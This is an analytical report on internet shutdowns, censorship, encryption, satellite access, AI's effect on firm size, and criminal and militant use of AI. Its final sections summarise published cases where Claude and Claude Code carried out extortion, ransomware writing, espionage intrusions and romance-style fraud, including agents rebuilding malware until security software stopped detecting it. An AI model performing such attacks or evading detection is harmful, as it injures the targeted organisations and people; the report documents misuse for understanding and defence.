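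Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky objected in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) that much of the criticism the censors had left alone was a reply to official requests for comments on policy. Unsolicited criticism was censored more often. The data also come from 2011 to 2013, and the authorities have since made criticism riskier. From September 2013, for example, a user could go to prison for a post that a court judged false and defamatory if it was reposted 500 times. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that censors cared most about coordination. Netwar theorists expected the internet to help scattered people act together, and the Chinese state censored that collective action while letting much of the talk continue.

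### Internet shutdowns

Governments without China's large censorship workforce can use a cruder tool, the internet shutdown, which deliberately makes the internet or some of its services unusable for a particular population or place. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. The group's figures are 304 for 2024 and 289 for 2023, and its reports for 2018 to 2022 gave between 155 and 213 a year. In 2016 only 28 countries had shutdowns, according to The Wire (2026).

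Better reporting may account for some of the rise, since the coalition that collects these cases has grown from about 70 organisations to more than 366. A ban on one messaging app also counts as one shutdown, the same as cutting off a whole country. Iraq's six shutdowns to stop cheating in school exams included 36 separate nationwide cuts. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker, which uses narrower criteria, listed only 96 cases from January 2025 to January 2026.

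Armed conflict prompted 125 of the internet shutdowns in 2025, and protests or political instability prompted 64. India has imposed more than twice as many shutdowns since 2019 as any other country, and nearly all of India's covered only a district or a region, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026).

To restrict internet access, a government usually needs only to give orders to the few companies that connect its citizens. It can have them turn off mobile data in one city, or slow connections until nothing loads, as Togo did from nine in the morning until midnight for two months in 2025. It can also have them block particular services. Rosson and Anthonio counted a record 94 such blocks in 2025, most often of Facebook or WhatsApp.

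People get round these blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a computer abroad so that the local provider cannot see where it is going. Tor, the software behind darknet markets, works in a similar way. Both need a working connection to the outside world, so they are much less useful in a complete cut-off. During one, people turn to satellite links and apps that pass messages directly from phone to phone, or wait until they can get their material out. During a five-day blackout in Tanzania in October 2025, activists managed to get recordings of police killings published abroad in small batches.

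### Iran in 2026

Iran has done this on the largest scale. Its internet providers reach the rest of the world mainly through a gateway that a state company operates. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, the authorities removed many Iranian networks from the internet's routing tables, which networks use to find each other. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that the visible share of Iran's addresses fell from 85 to 55 per cent. In 2022 the government cut off only mobile phones, and only at night, to limit the economic damage.

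By 2026 Iran was using a subtler method. Its networks stayed in the directory, but the gateway discarded the data sent to them. This let officials keep chosen users connected, and it hid the shutdown from monitors who looked only at the directory. On the evening of 8 January, during mass protests, the gateway cut traffic to almost nothing in a little over two hours. By 16 January the number of visible computers had fallen by between 94 and 99 per cent on the networks of the state telecoms company, the commercial providers and the mobile operators alike. Such similar falls are unlikely if the companies were acting independently.

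The January shutdown was hasty. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that it also took down the National Information Network, a domestic system that Iran built so that banks and official services could work without the wider internet. It even disabled the SIM cards that exempt officials from filtering. Security forces crushed the protests and killed thousands of people, so nobody can say how much the shutdown contributed to ending the protests.

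Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. This time the domestic network kept working, and the shutdown lasted 88 days. NetBlocks, a monitoring group, called it the longest national shutdown on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026). *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by IODA, an internet monitoring project at Georgia Tech, describes how the authorities launched "Internet Pro" in April, which gave approved businesses and state bodies access to the global internet while everyone else stayed on the domestic network.

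Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost of the shutdown at $30–40 million a day, or about $3 billion over 88 days, and thought indirect losses were probably twice as much. About 10 million people in Iran have jobs that depend on the internet, according to the article. At times, Tehran residents paid around $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly a hundred times the normal price. Estimates of the losses are rough, however. The Internet Society's tracker gives a combined loss of about $83 million for all countries over 12 months, which Iran alone would have lost in three days at the Chamber member's estimate of direct costs.

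On 26 May the government began to restore access. Traffic that day peaked at 40 per cent of its highest level earlier in the year, and nearly all the new web requests came from Tehran, according to Cloudflare (2026), an American company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) describes the result as possibly a new "hybrid" form of shutdown. According to Vesti.az (2026), Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has since argued against heavy filtering on security grounds, saying that it weakens the state's control by driving people to VPNs and that Iran suffered for this in its recent wars. Such tools kept millions of Iranians partly connected during the war of June 2025, according to Aceto and colleagues.

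### Encrypted messages

Since 2016 WhatsApp has encrypted messages end to end, so only the sender and the recipient can read them. If the man in Karachi had used it, an American order would have produced records of whom he contacted and when, but not what he wrote. This is a loss for any state that relied on the panopticon effect.

Blocking an encrypted service can also be difficult. In 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram, which had refused to give the security service its encryption keys. Telegram kept moving to new addresses on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The Russian regulator blocked millions of those addresses, which disrupted unrelated shops and other businesses, but most Telegram users stayed connected. Russia gave up in 2020. In 2025 it restricted calls on both Telegram and WhatsApp and promoted Max, a state-backed messaging app, copying China's approach of building a domestic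 hub.

Encryption does not protect users if the police run the service. From 2019 to 2021 the FBI secretly operated Anom, a supplier of encrypted phones that criminals recommended to one another, and received a copy of every message. More than 12,000 devices were in use when police in over a dozen countries ended the operation and announced more than 800 arrests. Like the Dutch officers who ran Hansa, the FBI exploited the fact that people who cannot trust each other tend to gather around a supplier they think they can trust.

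### Satellite internet

Starlink, a service of the American company SpaceX, connects rooftop dishes directly to satellites, bypassing the national gateway. It was one of the few ways to get online in Iran in January. Mohammad Hafez Hakami, Iran's deputy communications minister, said on 30 September that if Starlink spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, interpreted this mainly as an attempt to discourage buyers, because a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and the state's own work, and might not affect terminals with batteries. Even so, Hakami was admitting that the shutdowns depend on equipment the state controls.

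Governments can restrict satellite internet. Iran passed a law in 2025 that punishes the use of unauthorised terminals with prison, and possibly with death if the user meant to act against the state. It jammed Starlink in January. The head of its National Cyberspace Centre later called this a complete success, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026), though he had reason to exaggerate. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before. Most needed no advanced technology. Officials in Syria and Houthi-controlled Yemen confiscated the dishes, and Chad cut off two refugee camps for three days by demanding a new permit fee.

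States can use the dishes too. Iran's foreign ministry said on 30 November that seized terminals were "lawful spoils", and neither confirmed nor denied reports that its forces had used Starlink in attacks on American bases, according to Reuters' *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026). SpaceX denied that Iran was using the service, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026). Starlink is also a hub, since users who bypass Tehran's gateway depend instead on one company, which is subject to American law.

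### States too weak to impose control

Myanmar had more internet shutdowns than any other country in 2025, with 95, but its military government does not control the whole country. Six parties to the civil war, some of them resistance forces, shut down satellite internet by closing Starlink cafés, confiscating equipment or arresting owners. The resistance forces said they were trying to stop leaks that could guide air strikes. A high count can therefore reflect several armed groups fighting over a country's communications rather than control by one government. Nepal's government could not keep its ban on 26 platforms in place for a week.

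Criminals have exploited these gaps. Along Myanmar's border with Thailand, large compounds house gangs that defraud people online. In 2025 Thailand twice cut off electricity, phone lines and internet service to the area. The compounds switched to generators and Starlink, and sold power to their neighbours at a large mark-up, so the cut-off hurt ordinary residents more than the gangs. Closing the Starlink route took action by SpaceX, which owns the satellites. In October 2025 the company said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar.

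## Have networks displaced firms, and is AI changing that?

Most firms are hierarchies, so the internet should have threatened them as well as states. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase argued that firms exist because giving orders saves transaction costs. A publisher who employs a designer, for example, does not have to find and bargain with one for every book. He also argued that a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the task on the market.

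Cheap communication seems likely to shrink firms. In *The Dawn of the E-Lance Economy* (1998), Thomas Malone and Robert Laubacher of MIT predicted that freelancers linked by computer would form temporary networks and take over much of the work of large corporations.

Coase had already pointed out that an invention like the telephone makes it cheaper both to use the market and to manage people, and that firms shrink only if the first cost falls by more. Suppose it costs the publisher $100 to find and check a freelancer for each book cover, and $60 to manage a staff designer who does the same work. If the internet cuts these costs to $30 and $20, she keeps her staff designer, even though using freelancers has become much cheaper. If it cuts them to $30 and $40, she switches to freelancers. Because either result is consistent with the theory, we need evidence to determine how the internet has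 affected firms.

### Wikipedia and Linux

Malone and Laubacher's main example was Linux, the core of a computer operating system. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, began it in 1991 and invited strangers to improve it over the internet. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler called this way of working "peer production" in *Coase's Penguin* (2002), whose title refers to the Linux mascot. Volunteers choose tasks they know they can do, so no manager has to assign the work or find out who is good at what. Benkler thought peer production would succeed where a project divides into small pieces that are easy to check and combine.

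An encyclopaedia fits that description well. Wikipedia's founders first tried Nupedia, whose expert-written articles went through seven stages of review. It finished only about two dozen articles in three years. Wikipedia, which anyone could edit, opened in January 2001 and had thousands of articles within months. Its English edition now has about seven million. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* ended its print edition in 2012.

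Wikipedia and Linux both have some central authority. Editors of the English Wikipedia elect a committee that makes binding rulings on disputes and can ban people from the site, but nobody can order an editor to write anything. Torvalds and a group of senior programmers decide which changes enter the official version of Linux. A programmer who dislikes their decision can copy the code and start a rival version. The occupiers of Gezi Park could not settle disagreements this way, because there was only one park.

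Companies soon found it worthwhile to pay programmers to work on Linux. The Linux Foundation's 2017 report on the project attributed about 8 per cent of recent changes to unpaid developers, down from about 15 per cent in 2012. Intel's staff alone contributed 13 per cent. Intel gains when a free operating system runs well on its chips, so it makes sense for the company to fund work on something it cannot sell. Other firms earn money from related products and services. Red Hat sold support for Linux, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. Google gives phone makers Android, which it built on Linux, and profits from advertising and the app store. Peer production took business from firms that sold encyclopaedias and rival operating systems, but employees of other firms came to do most of the work on Linux.

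### Bigger firms and platforms

Large firms have increased their share of the American economy since the internet began. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) collects the evidence. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across the private sector, the top four firms' share of their industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

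Small shops were losing ground well before most people were online, so the internet can't explain all of their decline. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, which let managers there see what each store was selling and decide what it should stock. More broadly, industries that spend more on information technology have become more concentrated. Firms that invest heavily in it tend to increase their sales more than their staff, so a firm can dominate its market without employing many more people. These are correlations, and successful firms may just have more money to spend on computers.

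Platforms such as Uber move work outside the firm, as Malone and Laubacher expected, but still coordinate it centrally. Uber had about 31,000 employees at the end of 2024 and more than seven million drivers and couriers, most of whom it treats as independent contractors. Its app finds the passenger, sets the fare, takes the payment and removes drivers with poor ratings. These tasks carry the transaction costs that Coase had in mind, and Uber takes a cut of each fare for handling them. Drivers rarely deal with each other. In this report's terms, a platform is a hub, as the darknet markets were, and its owner is a hierarchy.

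### Why AI agents might shrink firms

An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could take over some of the work that platforms do. The publisher's agent could ask forty designers for a price, haggle with the best five and check the finished cover against the contract. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if agents lower the costs of finding prices, negotiating and enforcing agreements, the most efficient size for a firm may shrink. It adds that skills now go out of date faster, which makes it expensive to keep a broad range of them in-house.

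It also expects limits, because a company that has spent years adjusting its work around one system of customer records cannot easily hand pieces of that work to whichever supplier is cheapest that week. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that if a bank uses several suppliers' agents to make lending decisions and they wrongly refuse a loan, somebody still has to explain and defend the refusal. That is a reason to keep the work inside the bank even when buying it would be cheaper.

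Cheap agents could also make large firms larger. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), agents keep improving with more data, and a firm can copy an improvement to all its agents at once. A firm can't copy a human employee's experience that way. If each extra unit of work then costs less than the last, the firm with the most work has a growing advantage.

### Why AI might favour headquarters

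Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the most developed argument for centralisation, in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They begin with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge needed for good decisions is scattered among millions of people and much of it is never written down. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers would rather wait than accept a substitute. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide.

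Their model has a headquarters and two café managers, and it compares headquarters owning the cafés with the managers owning them. Ownership matters because no contract can cover every eventuality. A manager who owns her café still has a business if she falls out with headquarters, so she has a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. But if headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them.

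Let V be the value that a little extra effort by the manager adds when she works with headquarters and they have only her café. Coordinating both cafés multiplies this by λ (lambda). If she owns the café and breaks with headquarters, she can produce a fraction α (alpha) of V alone. The model shares out the profit by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties might have joined. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for her extra effort is:

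- λV/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- V/6 + αV/2 if she owns hers

Multiplying both by 6/V shows that the manager has a stronger incentive under headquarters' ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentives are never weaker when it is the owner, so this condition is enough to make centralisation more efficient. If the manager could produce a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60 per cent to meet the condition.

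Hayek's objection can be added to the model by assuming that each manager's knowledge stays in her head. Headquarters can then own the other café's ovens but gets nothing from them without that café's manager. With only one manager taking part, there is nothing to coordinate, so λ drops out and her reward under central ownership falls to V/6. If she can produce anything alone, this is less than the V/6 + αV/2 she gets when managers own the cafés. The managers should therefore own them, however large the possible gains from coordination.

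Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes the restriction. Systems trained on sales records, sensor readings and transcripts of expert workers can extract much of what the manager knows. Headquarters can then own that knowledge along with the oven, so the original condition applies again.

Headquarters still has too much to read. If it can handle only K of N cafés, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés, α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle 25, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 4.8. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the multiple has to be only about 1.2. Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, tried something like this in the 1980s, using software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

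Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because people still read faces and handle rare cases better than machines do in some fields, a distant controller may react too slowly, and the law may require a human to decide. They expect fewer such cases as AI improves. They also mention that AI could have the opposite effect, because headquarters' knowledge may become portable too. This possibility deserves more weight than they give it. An independent café owner with a good AI model can get advice on pricing, purchasing and tax that once only a chain could afford, which would raise α.

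A bigger limitation for the question of networks is that managers in the model cannot form a partnership without headquarters. The model assumes that they deal only with headquarters, partly because a hub needs far fewer links than direct dealings among everyone. The number of links was the usual argument against all-channel networks, and cheap bargaining agents are supposed to weaken it. The model can therefore show when a headquarters does better than separate owners who deal with it one by one, but not whether it does better than a hundred café owners whose agents buy flour and share recipes together.

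### More founders, few more employers

Americans are filing more applications to start businesses. Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, reports 501,609 applications in October 2026, the seventh month in a row above half a million. The monthly average from January 2025 to October 2026 was about 70 per cent above that of 2018–2019. But an application is only a request for a tax number, and only 6.8 per cent of October's applicants planned to pay wages. The Census Bureau expects about 28,000 of the month's applications to lead to a business with employees within a year.

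Comparing October with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) shows that total applications rose by 1 per cent over eight months, while applications with planned wages fell by 11 per cent. The stock exchange company Nasdaq found a similar split. It attributes the growth in one-person firms to AI, and nearly half of that growth came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology and finance. But Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) notes that tax changes also pushed Etsy and eBay sellers to register as businesses. The boom began during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can explain at most the later part of it.

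A few of these founders do very well. Maor Shlomo, who had built a company of more than 100 people, set out to do without employees and created Base44, a tool for making software with AI, in four months (Nolan 2026, *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*). Wix, a large website-building company, bought Base44 in 2025 for about $80 million, so that year's best-known solo success became part of a hierarchical firm.

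The typical solo founder is doing worse. Solo founders accounted for 63 per cent of the corporations formed early in the second quarter of 2026 through Atlas, a service for setting up companies run by the payments company Stripe. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that median revenue in a solo company's first six months fell by 23 per cent in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19 per cent. Protest campaigns followed a similar pattern, with more weak attempts as they became easier to start. Teams also overtook solo founders with time, and after two years the top tenth of companies with several founders earned 53 per cent more than the top tenth of solo ones, although the gap nearly closed among the very best companies without outside investors. Stripe sells services to founders, so it has an interest in encouraging them, which makes the unflattering figures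 more believable.

Startups that do hire are hiring fewer people. *AI-Native Firms*, by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, found that companies built around AI were 25 per cent smaller than others of the same industry and age that had been through Y Combinator, a programme for startups. They had proportionately fewer managers, and investors valued them about as highly. The size gap was only 12 per cent in a broader sample of venture-backed companies, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that startups whose work AI could do cut jobs within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, but that new firms made up for the losses. Coase's theory roughly predicts more and smaller firms if AI has cut the cost of using the market. The same pattern would also appear if AI did the work of junior staff and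 firms dealt with each other as before.

### Large firms use AI more

Among established businesses, large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. In October 2026, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 per cent of those with one to four, according to Census figures compiled by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with 20 or more staff but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

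These figures overstate the lead somewhat. A firm of 5,000 counts as a user if one department uses AI, so large firms would score higher even if their workers were no more likely to use it than anyone else's. The survey also covers only businesses with employees, which leaves out the one-person companies where AI may matter most.

AI suppliers are far more concentrated than AI users. More than half of businesses in a sample drawn from company spending records paid for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that Anthropic was the most common provider among them, ahead of OpenAI, with xAI much smaller. The data exclude free tools and AI built into other software. A few companies also build the data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, much of it for AI, and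 have spent more each year since. A solo founder with no staff may therefore depend heavily on one or two very large firms, which can change their prices or refuse to serve her.

### Forecasts and results

So far AI has barely changed the size of existing firms. In the Census Bureau's survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7 per cent of businesses said that AI had not affected their headcount over the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, points out that large and small firms gave similar answers. Most of those firms were not yet using AI, so they had little reason to report a change. But Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries where 69 per cent of firms used AI, and nine in ten still reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three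 years.

The larger claims are forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted billion-dollar companies with one employee, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict a larger average firm, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Both predictions could come true, since a few very large firms can coexist with millions of tiny ones that rent services from them. The executives in the survey expected much smaller changes over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4 per cent and jobs falling 0.7 per cent. Their employees expected AI to add jobs.

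## What have criminals and militants done with AI so far?

Some criminals have gained more from AI than most of the firms in those surveys, judging by the cases that AI developers have published. A developer can see what a criminal asked its model to do, but to know how much the model helped, we also have to work out what the criminal could have done without it. Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with the other means available, such as a search engine, a manual or a hired expert. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock gives a burglar no uplift if a free video would have taught him just as well.

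AI can increase harm in several ways, and a simple formula keeps them apart. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply it to terrorism, but it works for crime too:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity

Suppose 100 extortionists a year each attack one company, 2 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If AI leads another 100 people to try and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $6 million a year, even though each successful attack does the same damage as before. With a weapon that could kill a million people, severity matters most, because raising the chance of one successful attack by just a tenth of a percentage point adds 1,000 expected deaths.

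The terms also affect each other. As with protest campaigns, making attacks easier to start may lead to more weak attempts, so the success rate can fall while total harm rises.

### Break-ins and extortion

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems were now carrying out cyberattacks as well as advising on them. Its main case was a lone criminal who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to extort at least 17 organisations. They included healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that AI automated essentially every part of the operation. Claude chose which files to steal,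 studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but nobody has published what the victims paid.

Anthropic described two other cases that August. A seller in Britain offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy, and apparently could not have written it without Claude. Before AI, most criminals who could not write ransomware had to join a gang and give its developers a share of each ransom. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning money for their government. Some of them could not write basic code unaided.

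Three months later Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Some outside researchers doubted that AI's share was so high, and Anthropic had published little evidence they could use to verify it.

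By the following year, other attackers were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the table lists the main ones alongside the two from 2025.

| Attacker | Disclosed | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone extortionist | August 2025 | At least 17 | Stolen data and ransom demands |
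| Chinese state-sponsored group | November 2025 | About 30 | A small number of successful intrusions |
| Russian espionage group | September 2026 | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from one government agency |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | September 2026 | No total given | Over a terabyte from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another firm |
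| French-speaking political hacker | September 2026 | 42 | Access to at least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking team that included two students | September 2026 | About 50 | Student data from one company; citizen records from one government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal | September 2026 | About 30 AI companies in four days | Access keys from one AI company; no access to the unreleased Claude model he wanted |

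Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The success rates in different rows are not comparable either. The French-speaking hacker got into a third of his targets, but those were political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, which are easier to break into than the banks and governments on the Chinese group's list.

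The figures for speed are more informative. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, which steals data and threatens to publish it, went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. At another victim, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. People still chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic also found that more AI autonomy did not mean more harm, since a person had directed every step in several of the worst cases. None of the operations depended on a method new to defenders. OpenAI had similarly reported in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster.

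Fraud has changed in a similar way. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to pose as a person in about three-quarters of the profiles. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio hired real people for jobs Claude could not do, such as live video calls. This kind of deception is old, and a human swindler can do it just as well, but only with a few victims at a time, so the term in the formula that AI has mostly increased is the number of attempts.

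### Who gained most?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, what Claude contributed and the possible damage. The proportion at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the next six. The user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match), so less skilled users often got as much dangerous help as skilled ones.

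Better detection may explain some of the increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Their scores measure how worrying the use was, so an account could score highly without a successful attack. Only 54 of the 832 users had Claude help them move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which is where most of the damage happens. The Chinese group of 2025 got the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users used at least as wide a range of methods. The group stood out because it built software that let Claude go from one stage of an attack to the next by itself.

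Individuals seem to have gained most, compared with what they could do before. The French-speaking hacker combined stolen records with tens of millions of rows of leaked data, then published a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement. A project like that used to need a team. The Russian espionage group already had a team, and AI mainly saved it time. For example, when security software detected one of its tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the software no longer detected it.

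But the states got the more valuable material, including the private messages of Ukrainian officials and designs for drone components. Anthropic goes too far in arguing that criminal groups now differ from state ones more in intent than in sophistication. A state can protect its hackers from arrest, and it has analysts and an army who can use what they steal. A criminal with the same AI model must still find a way to get paid without being caught.

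Some cases are hard to classify. The Chinese-speaking team in the table researched foreign governments and gathered material of interest to Chinese intelligence, but did most of its hands-on hacking against companies in China. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

None of these cases quite matches what netwar theory predicted. ShinyHunters is a loose network whose affiliates use their own tools, but the extortionist of 2025 and the French-speaking hacker had no partners to coordinate with. Someone who gives orders to a dozen AI agents is more like the head of a very small firm than a member of a network.

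In early 2025, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, expected AI agents to spread skills that only the richest attackers had. They thought a single agent able to replace a skilled human was probably a decade or more away, but that systems combining several specialised models were imminent. The forecast about combined systems has held up well. By 2026 the Chinese-speaking team in the table was using a lead agent that divided work among many others. The cases do not settle the forecast about a single agent, because people still directed and checked the agents.

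### Attack and defence

Defenders have AI too. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI would affect each. Attackers need to succeed only once and can choose the victim and the moment, while defenders design their own networks and can watch everything that happens on them. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, with no single answer for the whole field. Defenders also have unequal resources. A large bank can pay specialists to watch its systems around the clock, but a small charity cannot, and AI makes the charity worth an attacker's time.

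By mid-November 2026, security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck, a security firm, whose figures were reported by the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

Even at a steady 1.4 per cent, a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of fewer than 700. But a flaw goes on the record because somebody reported it, usually so that the software's maker could fix it, and some of the extra reports come from defenders with early access to AI developers' strongest models.

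### Militants and chatbots

Kempkey and colleagues explain why AI might help a terrorist plan an attack more than older sources do. A chatbot can answer questions, unlike a bomb-making manual, and no other person has to learn of the plot. A human mentor can also answer questions, but the police could listen in on any conversation. The Islamic State handler who talked Mohammad Daleel out of giving up in Ansbach was useful to the group because he could respond to Daleel, but their conversations also put the group at risk.

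Kempkey and colleagues judged it a "realistic possibility" that AI would soon increase both the number of attempted attacks and the proportion that succeed, and thought more capable agents would make both increases likely. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, a realistic possibility is slightly less than an even chance. These terms describe how probable a rise is, not how large it would be. Deadlier attacks seemed unlikely in the near term. A plotter still has to get materials, build something that works and use it without being noticed. Bomb-making manuals have been easy to find for decades, and they did not cause a surge in sophisticated attacks.

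Several people used AI to prepare acts of violence in 2025. In January a man died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas he had planned with a chatbot's help. In May a 16-year-old used AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. In June police in New York arrested a man for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks. He claimed that AI had helped him make it. Kempkey and colleagues also cite reports that AI played a part in planning the truck attack in New Orleans and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs, California.

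Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, reviewed the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases and found that AI had supplied nothing that would have been hard to get without it. He was not sure that even two of the three counted as terrorism. He described terrorists' adoption of AI as "ad hoc and experimental", even in propaganda. For example, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan used an AI-generated newsreader to claim attacks in 2024, but this never became its usual method. Organised criminals had moved much faster, above all in fraud. Wells suggests that criminals are pragmatic and have few ideological objections to AI, whereas some militants may distrust it.

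*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article in a journal of the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, is similarly sceptical, arguing that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable technology. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a Swiss pocket timer sold to remind motorists when their parking would run out. Many of today's militants also operate where few people are online. In Chad, only 13 per cent of the population used the internet in 2025.

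### Boko Haram's AI units

In July 2026 the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published a study that contradicts much of this. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. One faction is the Islamic State's West African branch. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both factions used AI to help with weapons, plan tactics, protect their secrecy and review missions afterwards.

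eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Juelich as saying that the factions had "really institutionalised" their use of AI, with dedicated units and chatbot training. Trainers from abroad gathered the senior people in a room and demonstrated on a big screen.

AI's usefulness varied. The Islamic State faction used it to work out how fighters could jump over trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich writes that the movement's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said it had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties.

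Her interviewees had last been involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. So the AI units already existed when Wells and others described terrorists' use of AI as slow. Those researchers had not seen the units because they were working from public cases. The interviewees may have misremembered, and some may have wanted to impress a researcher. The study also cannot show whether AI made attacks succeed more often. Still, 27 people from two rival factions gave broadly similar accounts, which is better evidence about an active armed group than a handful of court cases involving lone attackers.

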